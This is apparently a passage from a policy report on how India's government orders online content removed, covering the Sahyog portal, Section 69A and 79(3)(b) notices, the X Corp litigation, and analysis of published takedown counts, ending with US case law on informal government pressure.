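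Blocking orders can also target ordinary political argument. In February 2026 the ruling BJP called an opposition protest at Delhi's AI summit a "national shame." The journalist Anna M.M. Vetticad asked on X why attacks on Muslims and Dalits were not a matter of shame. The Wire reports that three days later X emailed her to say the IT ministry had issued a Section 69A order over the post.

### Section 79(3)(b), a condition that works like an order

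Under Section 79(3)(b), a company loses its safe harbor if the government or one of its agencies notifies it that material on its service is being used to commit an unlawful act, and it fails to remove the material quickly. The clause requires no committee or hearing and sets no penalty of its own. On paper, a company that ignores a notice loses only its immunity, and it can still argue in court that the material was lawful.

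Companies rarely take that option, although a parliamentary panel has said that no platform ever lost its safe harbor, even after complying late, according to ThePrint's *Sahyog portal* (2026). The threat of losing it may be enough to make platforms comply, or they may comply because they agree with most of the notices, many of which concern plain fraud.

Rule 3(1)(d) of the IT Rules, 2021 sets out the procedure for applying the condition. The IT ministry (MeitY) tightened this rule in October 2025, and its *Government notifies amendments to Rule 3(1)(d) of the IT Rules, 2021* (2025) describes the change as strengthening transparency, accountability and safeguards. Notices can now come only from an official of about joint secretary rank or, in the police, a specially authorized officer of at least deputy inspector general rank. Each notice must cite the law that the content breaks and identify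 the exact link. A more senior official of the same government reviews the notices every month.

Police do not seem to have followed the rank requirement everywhere. *‘Bid to eliminate the messenger’* (Singh, 2026) describes two notices from police in two Uttar Pradesh districts, which X forwarded to the freelance journalist Sachin Gupta in the summer of 2026. One concerned a video of a Hindu activist announcing that he would perform a ritual at an Islamic seminary. The other concerned a video of pilgrims blocking a highway, which the police said promoted violence. Gupta says that inspectors, several ranks below deputy inspector general, sent both, and that their superiors told him they knew nothing about the notices. If he is right, the notices were invalid under the government's rule.

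| | Section 69A | Section 79(3)(b) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can issue it | The central government only | Central ministries, state governments, senior police |
| Grounds | Six, listed in the act | Any unlawful act |
| Hearing before removal | Yes, except in emergencies | None |
| Who learns of it | The platform, and the author only sometimes | The platform |
| Cost of refusing | Up to seven years in prison | Loss of the safe harbor, possibly a police report |
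| Later check | Committee within 48 hours in emergencies; review committee every two months | Monthly review by an official of the same government |

An official who wants a post removed therefore has good reason to prefer Section 79(3)(b), which covers more kinds of content and takes less work.

### Sahyog, the Home Ministry's portal

In October 2024 the Home Ministry's Indian Cyber Crime Coordination Centre launched a website called Sahyog, Hindi for "cooperation." Officials use it to send Section 79(3)(b) notices, and companies log in to answer them. The government has not published the user manuals, but The Wire obtained one for companies and one for state agencies.

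An officer chooses a platform from a drop-down menu, enters a link or uploads many at once, and selects one or more reasons from a list. Supporting evidence is optional. Notices go directly to social networks, while those to internet providers pass through the telecom department. The company can remove the content, ask for more information, or enter its reasons for not complying.

If the company objects, the authorized officer decides whether the objection is valid. If the officer rejects it, they can repeat the request, and if the company still refuses, the next step is a show-cause notice, which demands that the company explain itself. If the officer rejects the explanation, they can proceed under Rule 7, which removes the safe harbor. The process is faster when the company does not respond. After 36 hours it gets a show-cause notice, and 12 hours later the portal lets the officer upload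 a first information report, the document that opens a criminal investigation in India. The portal's 40 listed contact officers include officials of civilian ministries, and The Wire asks how they came to have an option that belongs to the police.

This procedure makes it much harder to refuse than the statute suggests. A company that thinks a post is lawful has to persuade the side that sent the notice, and no judge or outside body takes part unless the dispute reaches a court.

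The users who wrote the posts have no role in the process. The manual for companies lists the "stakeholders" as the ministries, the authorized agencies and the intermediaries, and only they can see the reasons for an action on the portal's dashboard. According to Alt News (2026), a user whose post disappears from Instagram sees a notice that mentions legal requirements, but gets no copy of the order or case number and does not learn which authority asked.

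The portal's list of reasons includes child sexual abuse material, phishing, "fake news" and misinformation. The last two can easily cover a political claim that an official disputes, and neither is among the six grounds in Section 69A.

#### The automated link to Meta

Meta has connected its systems to the portal. The government's Press Information Bureau said on August 20, 2026 that the government set up the software link in 2025 at Meta's request. The Indian Express reported that Meta's platforms can now automatically remove content that officials mark on Sahyog, with no separate human review at the company. The Hindu had reported in April, citing a source at Meta, that India was one of a limited set of countries where Facebook and Instagram automatically restrict content based on local law. RSF's *India* (2026), a statement from the press-freedom group Reporters Without Borders, cites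 The Hindu's report in protesting the removal from Instagram of a video about land set aside for a data center.

Meta's *How we assess reports of content violating local law* says, by contrast, that the company reviews government requests in line with its commitments as a member of the Global Network Initiative. Both accounts could be true if Meta reviews some requests and automates others, but any review of content that the link removes automatically would have to come after the removal.

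Meta would have clear reasons to want the link. The government says it sent about 298,000 URLs for takedown between March and July 2026, or roughly 1,900 a day across all platforms. Lawyers could not examine that many in the time allowed, and automatic removal costs Meta almost nothing per post.

Automation also makes it harder to tell a government order from a mistake. In May 2026 Meta blocked a reel showing the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi with the new chief minister of Tamil Nadu, then restored it after criticism. The IT ministry said the block was Meta's internal error. Meta later restricted a video of Prime Minister Narendra Modi speaking to students and apologized for a technical glitch. The government probably did not order the restriction on Modi's video, which suggests that the automated systems do make mistakes. An opposition politician whose post disappears therefore cannot safely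 assume that an official asked for it.

Alt News also found that Instagram repeatedly removed one of Alt News's posts until the outlet deleted the name Burhan Wani, a Kashmiri militant whom Indian forces killed in 2016. A search for the name on Instagram returned no results. Alt News reports that Meta did not answer when asked whether it keeps a list of banned words or had received a government order. This is the Indian case most like an output filter on a chatbot, but it is not known whether the state was involved.

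### The 2026 deadlines, and the proposals that followed

On February 10, 2026, the IT ministry shortened the time companies have to comply, effective February 20. A company now has three hours to act on a court order or an official notice, down from 36. For some complaints from individuals, mainly about intimate images and impersonation, it has two hours, down from 24. The limits apply at night and on weekends, and they leave no time for a review that would catch a notice with the wrong legal basis or an unauthorized signature. They also make the portal's 36-hour wait before a show-cause notice out of date, and it is unclear whether the Home Ministry has changed it.

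The same amendment introduced rules for AI-generated media. Platforms must ensure that synthetic images, audio and video carry a clear label and, where feasible, embedded data showing their origin. Large social networks must ask users to declare such content and must check the declarations. An intermediary whose tools create synthetic media must also take technical measures to stop users from making certain unlawful kinds, including deceptive depictions of real people or events. Unlike the rest of the Indian rules, this duty affects what an AI system will produce. It does not cover text, so it would not apply to a chatbot's written answer about a minister, but it might apply to a satirical image of the minister if an official considered the image deceptive.

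On March 30, 2026, the ministry proposed a larger change, a draft Rule 3(4) that would have required intermediaries to follow its written clarifications, advisories, directions, standard operating procedures and guidelines. ThePrint's *Comply or lose safe harbour* (2026) explains that no rule had tied such documents to the safe harbor before, so a platform could contest an advisory or delay acting on it without consequence. The draft would have made the safe harbor depend on following documents that the ministry can issue quickly and without Parliament, such as its 2024 advisory on AI models.

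Other parts of the draft widened the role of the committee that oversees online news. The Wire reports that the committee could have taken up any "matter" the ministry referred to it, not only complaints. The ministry described the proposals as clarificatory and procedural. The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital-rights group, called them "a dangerous expansion of executive power over online speech." In its *GNI Statement on India's Draft IT Amendment Rules 2026* (2026), the Global Network Initiative said the proposals would make substantive changes and warned of more censorship and weaker privacy.

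The ministry took comments on the proposals until April 14. In April, Open's *India's New IT Rules 2026 Focus on AI Content, Takedowns, and Oversight* (2026) described them as a draft, unlike the February rules on AI-generated content, which were already in force. As of early December 2026, the ministry does not appear to have adopted the proposals, and it has not announced that it has dropped them.

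### X Corp v. Union of India

X challenged the system in the Karnataka High Court on March 5, 2025. It asked the court to declare that Section 79(3)(b) gives officials no power to issue blocking orders, and it objected to joining Sahyog.

Both sides relied on the Supreme Court's main ruling on online speech, Shreya Singhal v. Union of India (2015). A law student had challenged several parts of the IT Act after police arrested two women over a Facebook post. The court struck down Section 66A, which made it a crime to send "grossly offensive" messages. It upheld Section 69A, largely because that section allows blocking only on narrow grounds and requires written reasons and a hearing. The court understood the hearing to include the author if the government can identify him. It also narrowed Section 79(3)(b), so that a company has to act only on a court order or a government notice, not on every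 user's complaint. The unlawful act must also relate to one of the grounds on which India's constitution allows limits on speech.

X argues that Section 69A and its rules already provide a complete procedure for blocking. It says Parliament would not have attached safeguards to that power and then put a second power without safeguards in a clause about immunity, because officials would never need the first. X also argues that the Supreme Court approved Section 69A because of its safeguards, so the government may not get the same result by a route that lacks them. On this reading, a Section 79(3)(b) notice is a warning that a company may have to defend a post, which it remains free to keep up.

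The government replied that the notice does only what the clause provides for, since it blocks nothing and leaves the choice to the company. Shreya Singhal partly supports this, because the court kept the clause's reference to government notice when it narrowed the clause, though it could have required a court order in every case.

The government also argued that officials needed a way to remove material that Section 69A does not cover, such as a fake investment app, a fraudster's advertisement or a sexual deepfake of a private person. Such material spreads within hours. Police forces in every state have to contact dozens of companies, many of them abroad, and a single portal replaces many separate emails. The manual for companies describes the aim as bringing all agencies and intermediaries together for "immediate action against the unlawful information." At a hearing in July 2025, Solicitor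 General Tushar Mehta said that his team had opened a verified X account in the name of the "Supreme Court of Karnataka," a court that does not exist, to show how easily anyone could impersonate an institution.

Much of this argument is persuasive for fraud. The government says about 51,000 of the links it sent between March and July 2026 concerned online scams and related crimes, and few people would want a committee hearing for each one. The argument is weaker for journalism and political criticism, because Section 69A already gives the government an emergency procedure that takes effect at once. The need for speed and the number of platforms don't explain why a journalist's video of pilgrims should go through the same form as an investment scam.

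#### The ruling of September 2025

Justice M. Nagaprasanna dismissed X's petition on September 24, 2025. According to *Karnataka High Court Refuses To Issue Notice On DIGIPUB News Foundation's Plea* (James, 2026), he held that Section 79(3)(b) operates independently and gives officers authority to issue blocking orders through Sahyog. This holding goes further than the claim that a notice merely informs a company.

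He also reasoned that X, as a foreign company, could not claim the freedom of speech that Article 19 of the constitution guarantees to citizens. He said Shreya Singhal did not control the case because it dealt with the intermediary rules of 2011, which the 2021 rules had since replaced. He said American free-speech doctrine had no place in Indian law, and that X obeyed takedown laws in the United States while resisting them in India. He thought that a country could not leave social media unregulated, and he praised Sahyog as "an instrument of public good."

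The treatment of Shreya Singhal is the most doubtful part of the ruling. In that case the Supreme Court was interpreting Section 79(3)(b) itself, whose wording has not changed, and new ministry rules do not normally change the meaning of the statute that authorizes them. X therefore has a better chance on this point than on the others. However, an appeal court could accept everything X says about the safeguards and still decide that a notice is lawful if the only penalty is the loss of immunity. The court would then have to ask whether notices that come with show-cause letters and a police-report button leave the company a choice.

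The point about citizenship matters more for AI providers. OpenAI and Google are also foreign companies, so under this ruling they could not use Article 19 to defend a chatbot's answers in an Indian court. They would need an Indian user to bring the free-speech claim. DigiPub, an association of Indian digital news publishers, tried to do this in X's case, but the judge dismissed its application to join.

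#### The appeal

X and DigiPub each appealed to a two-judge bench of the same court. In the Bombay High Court, the comedian Kunal Kamra and the senior lawyer Haresh Jagtiani, who can both rely on Article 19, brought their own challenges to Sahyog. After the central government asked to have all four cases transferred to the Supreme Court, that court stayed them on July 22, 2026, in *Union of India v. DigiPub News India Foundation* (2026), and none has moved since.

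*Edition 34* of The Tech Trace, a newsletter whose writer reviewed the petition, sets out the government's reasons. The IT Rules apply across India, and different High Courts could reach different conclusions about them. The government said this had already happened, because the Karnataka court upheld Rule 3(1)(d) while the Bombay court relied on Shreya Singhal to strike down another rule, which let a government fact-checking unit label claims about the central government false. The Tech Trace argues that the two rulings need not conflict, because the Bombay case was about what users may not post and the Karnataka case is about how companies must remove it. Wanting one nationwide ruling is still reasonable, and the Supreme Court would probably have received the case eventually.

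The stay delays the challenge to Sahyog. It stopped the lawsuits but not the notices, so officials can keep using Sahyog while nobody in those four cases can argue against it. In September the Bombay court adjourned Kamra's and Jagtiani's petitions indefinitely. For a sense of the pace, the government filed its appeal over the fact-checking rule in December 2024, and the Supreme Court issued notice fifteen months later, in March 2026.

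In a related public-interest case about deepfakes, the Gujarat High Court directed X to join Sahyog, and in August X asked the court to modify that direction (LiveLaw, *X Moves Gujarat High Court Seeking Modification Of Direction*, 2026). The Supreme Court stayed that case as well in September, again after the government asked to have it transferred (Jain, *Supreme Court Stays Gujarat HC Proceedings In Plea To Regulate Deepfake*, 2026).

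The Supreme Court had apparently not ruled on the transfer or on the Sahyog portal's legality by early December 2026. Hindustan Times' *Sahyog Portal could detect, remove child abuse material* (2026) reports that in October, in a separate case about child sexual abuse material, the judges said they expected much more from the portal than it can currently do. Hardly anyone opposes using the portal for that purpose, so the remark is weak evidence of how the court would treat notices against journalists. It does suggest that the judges would rather improve the portal than abolish it.

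### What withheld users got from the Delhi High Court

Users who challenged Section 69A orders in Delhi had somewhat more success. On March 18, 2026 the IT ministry ordered X to withhold the account @DrNimoYadav, which had about 1.36 million followers, in India. X told the account's owner, Prateek Sharma, the next day. On March 27 the ministry wrote to offer him a hearing before the committee if he sent a government identity card. If the ministry had used the emergency procedure, the committee should have had the case by March 20.

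Sharma saw the order only because he sued. X filed a redacted copy at the first hearing on March 30, and the court record indicates that he received it then. His lawyer argued that the grounds in Section 69A did not apply and that the ministry had not given him a fair hearing. She offered to have him delete the disputed posts if his account was restored, without giving up those arguments. The government asked the court to wait for the committee.

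In *Prateek Sharma v. Union of India*, decided on April 6, 2026, Justice Purushaindra Kumar Kaurav of the Delhi High Court ordered X to restore the account once it had temporarily blocked the listed posts. The committee would then decide whether the posts were lawful. The ministry could keep monitoring the account and act again if it found something objectionable.

A week later, Sandeep Singh got a similar order. X had withheld his account, @ActivistSandeep, since March 19, and he seems to have known even less. Delhi High Court's *Sandeep Singh v. Union of India* (2026) directs the committee to point out the objectionable posts to him at a hearing on April 15, nearly four weeks after the block. His account would be restored only after the hearing and after X had blocked those posts. Kaurav cited two other recent orders, for Kumar Nayan and Shilpa Kumari, as largely covering the same issue.

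Sharma and Singh gained in practice, because the court narrowed the ministry's blocks from whole accounts to particular posts. But the judge left every legal argument open, so neither man got a ruling on whether the order against him was lawful, and the disputed posts stayed down. The hearing also went to a committee of the same government that had ordered the blocks. Users who want their accounts back quickly have good reason to accept such terms, so courts seldom examine the orders themselves.

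Platforms can go to court quickly when they choose to. Telegram's challenge to an IT ministry order of June 16, 2026 was before a Delhi judge the next day (*Telegram FZ LLC v. Union of India*, Delhi High Court, 2026). Telegram had a copy of the order, which most users don't have.

A user affected by a Section 79(3)(b) notice has no committee to appear before, and even finding the right court can be difficult. The media company Molitics sued in Delhi but withdrew its petition on April 23 because of new information from the platform, presumably that the notice had been issued elsewhere. It was given permission to go to the High Court that had jurisdiction.

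## What the published counts of blocking orders show

The Delhi lawsuits involved a handful of accounts, but Indian officials now send companies well over a thousand links a day. Several published counts give some idea of the total. They all cover posts, accounts and web pages, not chatbot answers. They also use words like "order" for quite different things, so an apparent trend in them may not be real.

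Suppose a police officer sends Meta one notice listing 50 links, 49 to single posts and one to an account with 2,000 posts. Meta hides everything on the list, and its software then finds and hides 3,000 copies of the 49 posts. A newspaper could accurately report this as one order, 50 URLs or 3,050 restricted items. None of those totals would include the 2,000 posts in the account.

### Section 69A

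The longest series covers Section 69A, the blocking power that involves a committee. The IT ministry (MeitY) gave Parliament yearly totals for 2018 to 2020. It released the next two figures in reply to a request under the Right to Information Act, India's freedom-of-information law. For 2024 and 2025 there are only press reports of officials' figures, first in The Indian Express and then in Madhyamam's *Centre doubles online sites’ blocking in 1 year; claims AI, deepfake*.

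| Year | Figure | Unit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2,799 | URLs | IT ministry, to Parliament |
| 2019 | 3,635 | URLs | IT ministry, to Parliament |
| 2020 | 9,849 | URLs | IT ministry, to Parliament |
| 2021 | 6,096 | URLs | MeitY, information reply |
| 2022 | 6,775 | URLs | MeitY, information reply |
| 2024 (to December) | about 12,600 | "orders," probably URLs | The Indian Express, via Madhyamam |
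| 2025 (to December) | about 24,300 | "orders," probably URLs | The Indian Express, via Madhyamam |

The last two figures probably count URLs, because Madhyamam reports around 6,000 "orders" for each of the earlier years, close to the ministry's URL totals for 2021 and 2022. The ministry's URL counts are also imprecise, since a URL in its reply can be a single post or an entire website.

According to MeitY, the committee met 39 times in 2021 and 53 times in 2022, so an average meeting recommended blocking 156 links in the first year and 128 in the second. At five minutes a link, an average 2021 meeting would have lasted 13 hours. Links on one subject probably arrive in batches that the committee can judge together, but it can hardly have considered each post for long. The ministry's secretary then approved blocking all 12,871 links that the committee recommended. The committee could have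 turned down many requests before that point, so the secretary's approvals alone don't show that requests went through unchecked. The ministry did not say how many requests it received.

Officials attribute the steep rise since 2023 to manipulated material, especially deepfakes and other AI-made content. Part of the rise may come from two large batches of orders to X in 2025. X said the government ordered it to block more than 8,000 accounts in May, during India's military conflict with Pakistan, and another 2,355 in July, RSF reports. The July demand came with a threat of criminal penalties, which suggests it was made under Section 69A. If the ministry counted each account as one link, the two batches make up over 40% of the 2025 total. Without them the figure would be about 13,900, only a tenth more than in 2024. Nobody outside the government can check this, and *Free Speech in India 2025*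 (2025), from the Free Speech Collective, which tracks violations of free expression, notes that details of all the accounts are not public. However, The Indian Express reported that blocking stayed high after May.

### Sahyog and the order every 68 seconds

The figures for Sahyog, the Home Ministry's portal for Section 79(3)(b) notices, show a far more dramatic increase. An information request by The Indian Express found 130 notices by April 8, 2025, as Madhyamam's *130 censorship orders issued to online platforms via Sahyog portal* reported. The total for the portal's first year, to October 2025, was 2,312 orders to 19 platforms. The newspaper then reported nearly 195,000 orders to Instagram, Facebook and YouTube from March to July 2026. Dureja, in *1 takedown order every 68 seconds*, gives both totals. The title comes from this calculation:

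- March to July has 31 + 30 + 31 + 30 + 31 = 153 days.
- 195,000 orders ÷ 153 days ≈ 1,275 orders a day.
- 86,400 seconds in a day ÷ 1,275 ≈ 68 seconds per order.

The government called the newspaper's article misleading and published a higher figure of its own. Business Today's *India seeks takedown of nearly 3 lakh social media posts* (2026) reports it as 298,000 URLs for the same five months, over 82% of them (about 244,000) from state governments. (A lakh is 100,000.) Other reports soon misstated this figure. Mishra (2026), in *Govt sought removal of 2.44 lakh URLs in five months*, gave the states' share as the national total, and *Govt debunks article claiming content blocks surged during Delhi protests* (2026), from the public broadcaster's News On AIR, put the total at "over two URLs."

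| Period | Figure | Unit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| To March 31, 2025 | 111,185 | pieces of content blocked under Section 79(3)(b), on and off the portal | Home Ministry annual report, via The Wire |
| October 2024 to April 8, 2025 | 130 | Sahyog notices | information request, via Madhyamam |
| October 2024 to October 2025 | 2,312 | Sahyog orders to 19 platforms | information request, via Dureja |
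| March to July 2026 | about 195,000 | "orders" to Instagram, Facebook and YouTube, mostly through Sahyog | The Indian Express, via Dureja |
| March to July 2026 | about 298,000 | URLs sent to platforms | government, via Business Today |

Going from 2,312 orders a year to 1,275 a day would be a two-hundredfold increase. *Meta Streamlines State Censorship in India with Automated Takedowns* (Iyer, 2026) compares roughly these two totals, as have many others, but they probably don't count the same thing. Dureja writes that one order can cover hundreds of posts or accounts. If the average order in 2026 had covered even ten URLs, officials would have sent nearly two million URLs, but they sent 298,000. That is about 1.5 URLs per order, or fewer if many of the URLs went to other platforms. So either almost every order in 2026 named a single URL, or the newspaper's data counted URLs as orders.

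The 2,312 orders may instead have been real orders with long lists of links attached. If they averaged 50 links each, an invented figure, the first year's total was about 116,000 links, and the 2026 pace of about 711,000 a year would be a sixfold rise. A different average would change the result.

The mix of platforms has the opposite effect. According to a summary by Ajmal IAS Academy, a coaching school for India's civil-service exams, 1,392 of the 2,312 orders went to WhatsApp and only 600 to Instagram, Facebook and YouTube together. A comparison limited to those three platforms would show an even larger rise. The number of demands has almost certainly grown a great deal, but these figures can't show by how much.

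The Home Ministry's own total has also been mistaken for a count of orders. The ministry counted 111,185 pieces of content, which The Wire, citing The Hindu, reported as an average of 290 "takedown orders" a day.

#### Who sent the links, and about what

The official breakdown suggests that most of the 195,000 orders came from the states, although headlines credited them to the central government. According to Alt News, the Indian Cyber Crime Coordination Centre, the central agency that runs Sahyog, sent 51,000 URLs. Those would be among the 54,000 that the states did not send, which leaves about 3,000 for the rest of the central government. Opposition parties govern several states, so without a state-by-state count it is impossible to tell how many links came from officials who answer to the prime minister's party and how many from officials who answer to its rivals.

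The government's main defense is that most of the unlawful content the Coordination Centre flagged over two years involved transnational financial fraud, child sexual abuse material, and offenses against women and children. That may well be true, but the Centre's 51,000 links are only 17% of the total, and the defense is little help in judging the 244,000 links from the states.

The government also estimated that Meta's 600 million Indian users post 78,703 pieces of content every 68 seconds, and said it was reasonable to expect that one of them might be unlawful. That rate is modest, and the real rate of illegal posts is probably higher. But the amount of unlawful content does not show whether officials picked out the right posts, which is what critics were asking.

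The published accounts also differ on timing. The Wire relays a senior official's remark to The Indian Express that a "considerable share" of the orders came during the student protests, particularly on Instagram. No monthly breakdown was available. The protests lasted from June 6 to July 25, or 50 of the 153 days, so even a steady flow would have put about a third of the orders, roughly 64,000, in that period. A "considerable share" could mean a third or three quarters, and only the latter would indicate a surge.

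### What Google and Meta count

Companies' transparency reports count official demands and the companies' responses to them. They are a useful check on the government, though each company counts in its own way.

Google received 4,006 content removal requests from Indian agencies and courts in the first half of 2026, covering 65,091 items, or about 16 per request. *Content removal requests from Indian agencies, courts to Google jump 61 pc* (2026), by the Indian news agency IANS, reports that police sent 2,870 of the requests and courts 695. Defamation was the most common ground, cited in 2,130 requests. Google removed 19,883 items for violating local law and 1,415 under its own policies, together 33% of the items. It took no action on 19,402 and said it had too little information to act on 17,473.

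Of those requests, 3,399 concerned YouTube. The Indian Express reported that YouTube received about 15,000 orders in just five months, more than four times as many, which is further evidence that the newspaper's "orders" are not the same as Google's "requests". Google's reply rate also shows that a large company can decline or question many Indian demands and keep operating there, though much of what Google refused may have been weak defamation complaints rather than ministry notices.

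Meta's counts cover the items it restricted, not the items officials asked it to restrict. From July to December 2025, it restricted over 41,000 items in India and over 23 million in Indonesia, about 560 times as many. This does not mean that Indonesia was 560 times as censorious. According to Meta's *Content Restrictions Based on Local Law*, laws in a limited number of countries require the company to restrict content automatically and at scale, which produces the higher volumes.

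*Meta's content restrictions in India surge 131-Fold to 54.4 Lakh* (Fathima Zahra H, 2026) reports that Meta restricted 5.44 million items in India from January to June 2026, against 20.6 million in Indonesia and 27.1 million worldwide. The ratio of Indonesia's count to India's fell from 560 to below four in six months. The February rules that shortened India's deadlines also required platforms to block identical copies of flagged content automatically. Meta said that most of its actions reflected these automated requirements and not a matching rise in orders. That is consistent with the order count, since Facebook and Instagram received about 180,000 of the "orders" from March to July, or roughly one for every 30 items restricted, although the two periods overlap only partly.

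The 5.44 million is a fair measure of how much Indians could not see, whatever the reason for each restriction, but it greatly overstates the number of government decisions. It also omits some removals that governments requested, because Meta doesn't count content it removed for breaking its own policies. In August 2026 a Saudi regulator demanded restrictions on 183 accounts, pages and profiles, some of them for political satire and reporting on regional conflicts. Meta's *Case studies* records that the company restricted 91 in Saudi Arabia and removed the other 92 under its own Community Standards. By Meta's rule, only the 91 belong in the count. The other 92 may have broken the standards, but Meta might not have reviewed them without the demand.

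### What a compliance rate can show

In its appeal in Karnataka, X said it had received 29,118 official removal requests in the first half of 2025 and complied with 26,641 of them, or 91.49%. LexisNexis' *X Corp challenges legality of ‘Sahyog’ portal takedown process before Karnataka HC* reports that X offered the figure to rebut the judge's finding that it intended to defy Indian law. X therefore had a reason to want a high compliance rate. The compliance rate for removal requests on X's transparency page, *Information Technology Rules*, combines withheld posts, withheld accounts and accounts X acted against under its terms of service. If the court figure uses the same definition, some of the 26,641 requests may concern scam accounts that X would have suspended no matter who reported them.

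It is tempting to read 91% as a sign that about 91% of the requests were lawful, or else as a sign that X gives in to nearly everything. The number supports neither conclusion, because it combines how many requests were unlawful with how well the company spotted them. Let u be the share of requests that had no proper legal basis, d the share of those that the company refused, and f the share of proper requests that it refused by mistake. Then

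compliance rate = 1 − [u × d + (1 − u) × f]

Very different situations give the same result:

| Requests without a legal basis (u) | What the company did | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| 8.5% | Refused all of those and nothing else | 91.5% |
| 50% | Refused 17% of those and nothing else | 91.5% |
| None | Wrongly refused 8.5% of proper requests | 91.5% |
| Any share | Hid everything automatically | 100% |

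The company in the last row uses software that carries out each notice as it arrives, so its perfect score does not show whether the notices were lawful. X did not treat compliance as proof of legality, and in the same appeal it complained that police forces and ministries had ordered the removal of political criticism, news reports and parody.

A compliance rate does show how much practical power the requests have. By X's figures, it complied with about nine in ten removal requests from Indian officials, even though it was suing over the system and, according to The Wire, ignores police notices when it thinks the content is lawful. A sharp change in one company's rate would also be worth investigating, since it would mean that either the requests or the company's standards had changed.

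### What the counts leave out

To judge whether officials use these powers fairly, an outsider would need the text of the orders, the reasons for them, and a record of which ones were later overturned. India does not routinely publish any of these. In March 2025 a member of Parliament requested five years of blocking figures and asked whether the government would disclose its orders and reasons. MeitY's reply, *Blocking Websites of Magazines, Social Media and Journals* (2025), describes the rules at length but gives no figures, though the ministry had supplied such figures before, and makes no commitment to publish the orders or reasons.

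Information requests add little to the published counts. MeitY cited the confidentiality rule when someone asked about the review committee that can reverse Section 69A blocks, so the number of reversals is unknown. Surya and Usmani report in *Blocked, never told why* that a query about Sahyog notices got no answer and that only one police station replied to questions sent to the Delhi police.

Even a published count of reversals would miss mistakes. When Meta agrees that it restricted something unlawfully, it asks the government for an unblocking order before restoring the content, according to The Hindu's reporting in The Wire. The total can't fall much if the government has to approve corrections to its own demands. It is also unclear whether the ministry's figures reflect cases like Prateek Sharma's, in which a court narrowed a block on a whole account to a few posts.

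Users in India often do not learn who requested a removal. Meta usually tells users which authority sent the request, but it doesn't do so in India and six other places, including Brazil and Hong Kong, "primarily due to legal obligations and regulatory considerations." The journalists whose video about land for a data center disappeared in May 2026 received a notice that, as quoted by RSF, attributed the block to "Indian government/law enforcement authorities," which could mean any ministry or police force in the country. X often names the ministry but, according to Verfassungsblog, tells users that legal restrictions prevent it from saying more. In August 2026 Elon Musk announced that X would show which government had requested a restriction and why. An IT ministry official replied that X would have to follow Indian law, according to The New Indian Express's *X will have to comply with Indian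 law* (2026).

Researchers can't sort the restrictions by ministry or state without the authority's name, so any study of political bias in the restrictions has to start with the posts that users happen to report.

#### Protest posts and satire

The posts that users have reported are often plainly political. The day after a protest in Delhi on October 10, 2026, Instagram restricted a reel with over 11 million views that showed a woman clinging to a pole while police tried to detain her. Iyer describes this case and reports that the Software Freedom Law Center (SFLC.in), an Indian digital-rights group, had documented over 200 removals connected with the protests by the middle of the month. The group's post *Silencing Digital Dissent* (2026) calls them a crackdown on dissent. Facebook removed a satirical post by Shatarup Ghosh about Modi, The Wire reports. The film critic Prashanth Rangaswamy's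 satire targeted the DMK, a party based in Tamil Nadu, rather than the national government. He mocked its position on a bill, and X restricted the post within hours at the IT ministry's request.

In April, police in the state of Goa sent a one-page complaint about an Instagram account with over 150,000 followers, alleging "objectionable/defaming content" about people such as the state's chief minister. According to The Wire, the complaint cited no individual posts, although the rules require a notice to identify the exact link. Meta blocked the account in India. In a count of URLs, this account would be one entry, as would a fake investment ad.

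These examples prove that officials or automated systems have removed political speech, but they can't show how often, because they are not a representative sample. Journalists tell each other about removed posts, and news outlets can list their own, as The Wire did with 21 withheld posts. Fraudsters don't report the loss of a fake app to a digital-rights group. The Software Freedom Law Center finds that most of the removals after the youth protests were political, while the government says that most of what the Coordination Centre flags is crime. Both could be right about the material they have seen. The 200 posts from October are a small number by comparison with the links officials sent from March to July, which averaged about 200 every two and a half hours.

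The Home Ministry or Meta could settle most of this by releasing 400 notices chosen at random, which would let anyone estimate the political share to within about five percentage points. Even a 2% share would matter, because it would mean officials had flagged about 6,000 political links in five months.

The unofficial record of online censorship may be getting harder to keep. Around the start of November 2026, X received two notices in the name of the Delhi Police that asked it to remove or withhold three accounts that document online censorship, including the Software Freedom Law Center's. *Takedown requests on X against Indian accounts that document online censorship* (2026) reports that no authority had confirmed the notices as genuine by November 8 and that X's response was unknown.

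### Why chatbot orders would barely register

AI appears in these counts as a subject of posts. In the second half of 2025, Meta restricted over 22,000 items in India, more than half of its total for the country, under court orders about AI-generated content concerning local politicians. The orders covered content that people had uploaded and did not require any AI provider to change what its tool produces.

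The Indian government does not seem to publish a count of orders about chatbot answers, and the units used in existing counts, such as web links, would suit one badly. For example, the IT ministry's January 2026 demand that X review Grok's guardrails has no web link to count.

Social networks have received demands of this kind too. In August 2026 Vietnam's Ministry of Public Security told Meta to adjust the algorithms of Threads, its text-posting app, to limit the spread of content about a 2025 traffic incident. Meta risked losing Threads in Vietnam if it refused. It removed certain topics from the app's list of trending subjects in Vietnam but left the posts up. Iyer reports that on the day of the October protest in Delhi, India's IT ministry asked Meta to review its recommendation algorithms so that users would not get "disproportionate exposure" to a limited set of narratives. Neither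 demand came with a list of posts to hide, so nobody can tell from the number of restricted items whether Meta obeyed. An instruction to OpenAI to soften ChatGPT's answers about a minister would likewise add one to a count of orders and nothing to a count of URLs, even if it changed what millions of people read.

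## US lawsuits over informal government pressure

Outsiders would need a company's files or the government's to learn whether the company obeyed such a demand, and a US judge can order both to hand them over. The record in Murthy v. Missouri, the largest American case over informal pressure, had more than 26,000 pages, including many emails between officials and social networks. The plaintiffs still lost in the Supreme Court because they couldn't connect the restrictions on their own posts to particular officials.

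The leading cases concern books, insurance, social networks and an app store, not chatbots, but a court would start from the same rules in a US lawsuit over pressure on an AI provider.

### When a request becomes a threat

A Rhode Island commission for the protection of "youthful morals" sent a book distributor notices listing publications it considered objectionable. The notices said that the commission had a duty to recommend prosecutions to the attorney general, that local police had the lists too, and that cooperation would make a referral unnecessary. A police officer then visited to check whether the distributor had complied. The distributor stopped circulating the publications, and the publishers sued. The commission argued that it had only advised booksellers of their legal rights. In Bantam Books v. Sullivan (1963), the Supreme Court sided with the publishers. The commission had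 no power to punish anybody, but the distributor reasonably understood its notices as a threat, so its compliance wasn't voluntary.

Officials are usually less blunt than that. In Okwedy v. Molinari (2003), a New York City borough president wrote to a billboard company about a church's controversial billboard. He made no explicit threat, but he used official letterhead, told the company to contact his legal counsel and mentioned how much it benefited from its billboards in his borough. The federal appeals court for the Second Circuit, which covers New York, held that the letter could be an implicit threat. In Penthouse v. Meese (1991), another appeals court doubted that officials violate anyone's rights when they criticize or embarrass a company without threatening a sanction.

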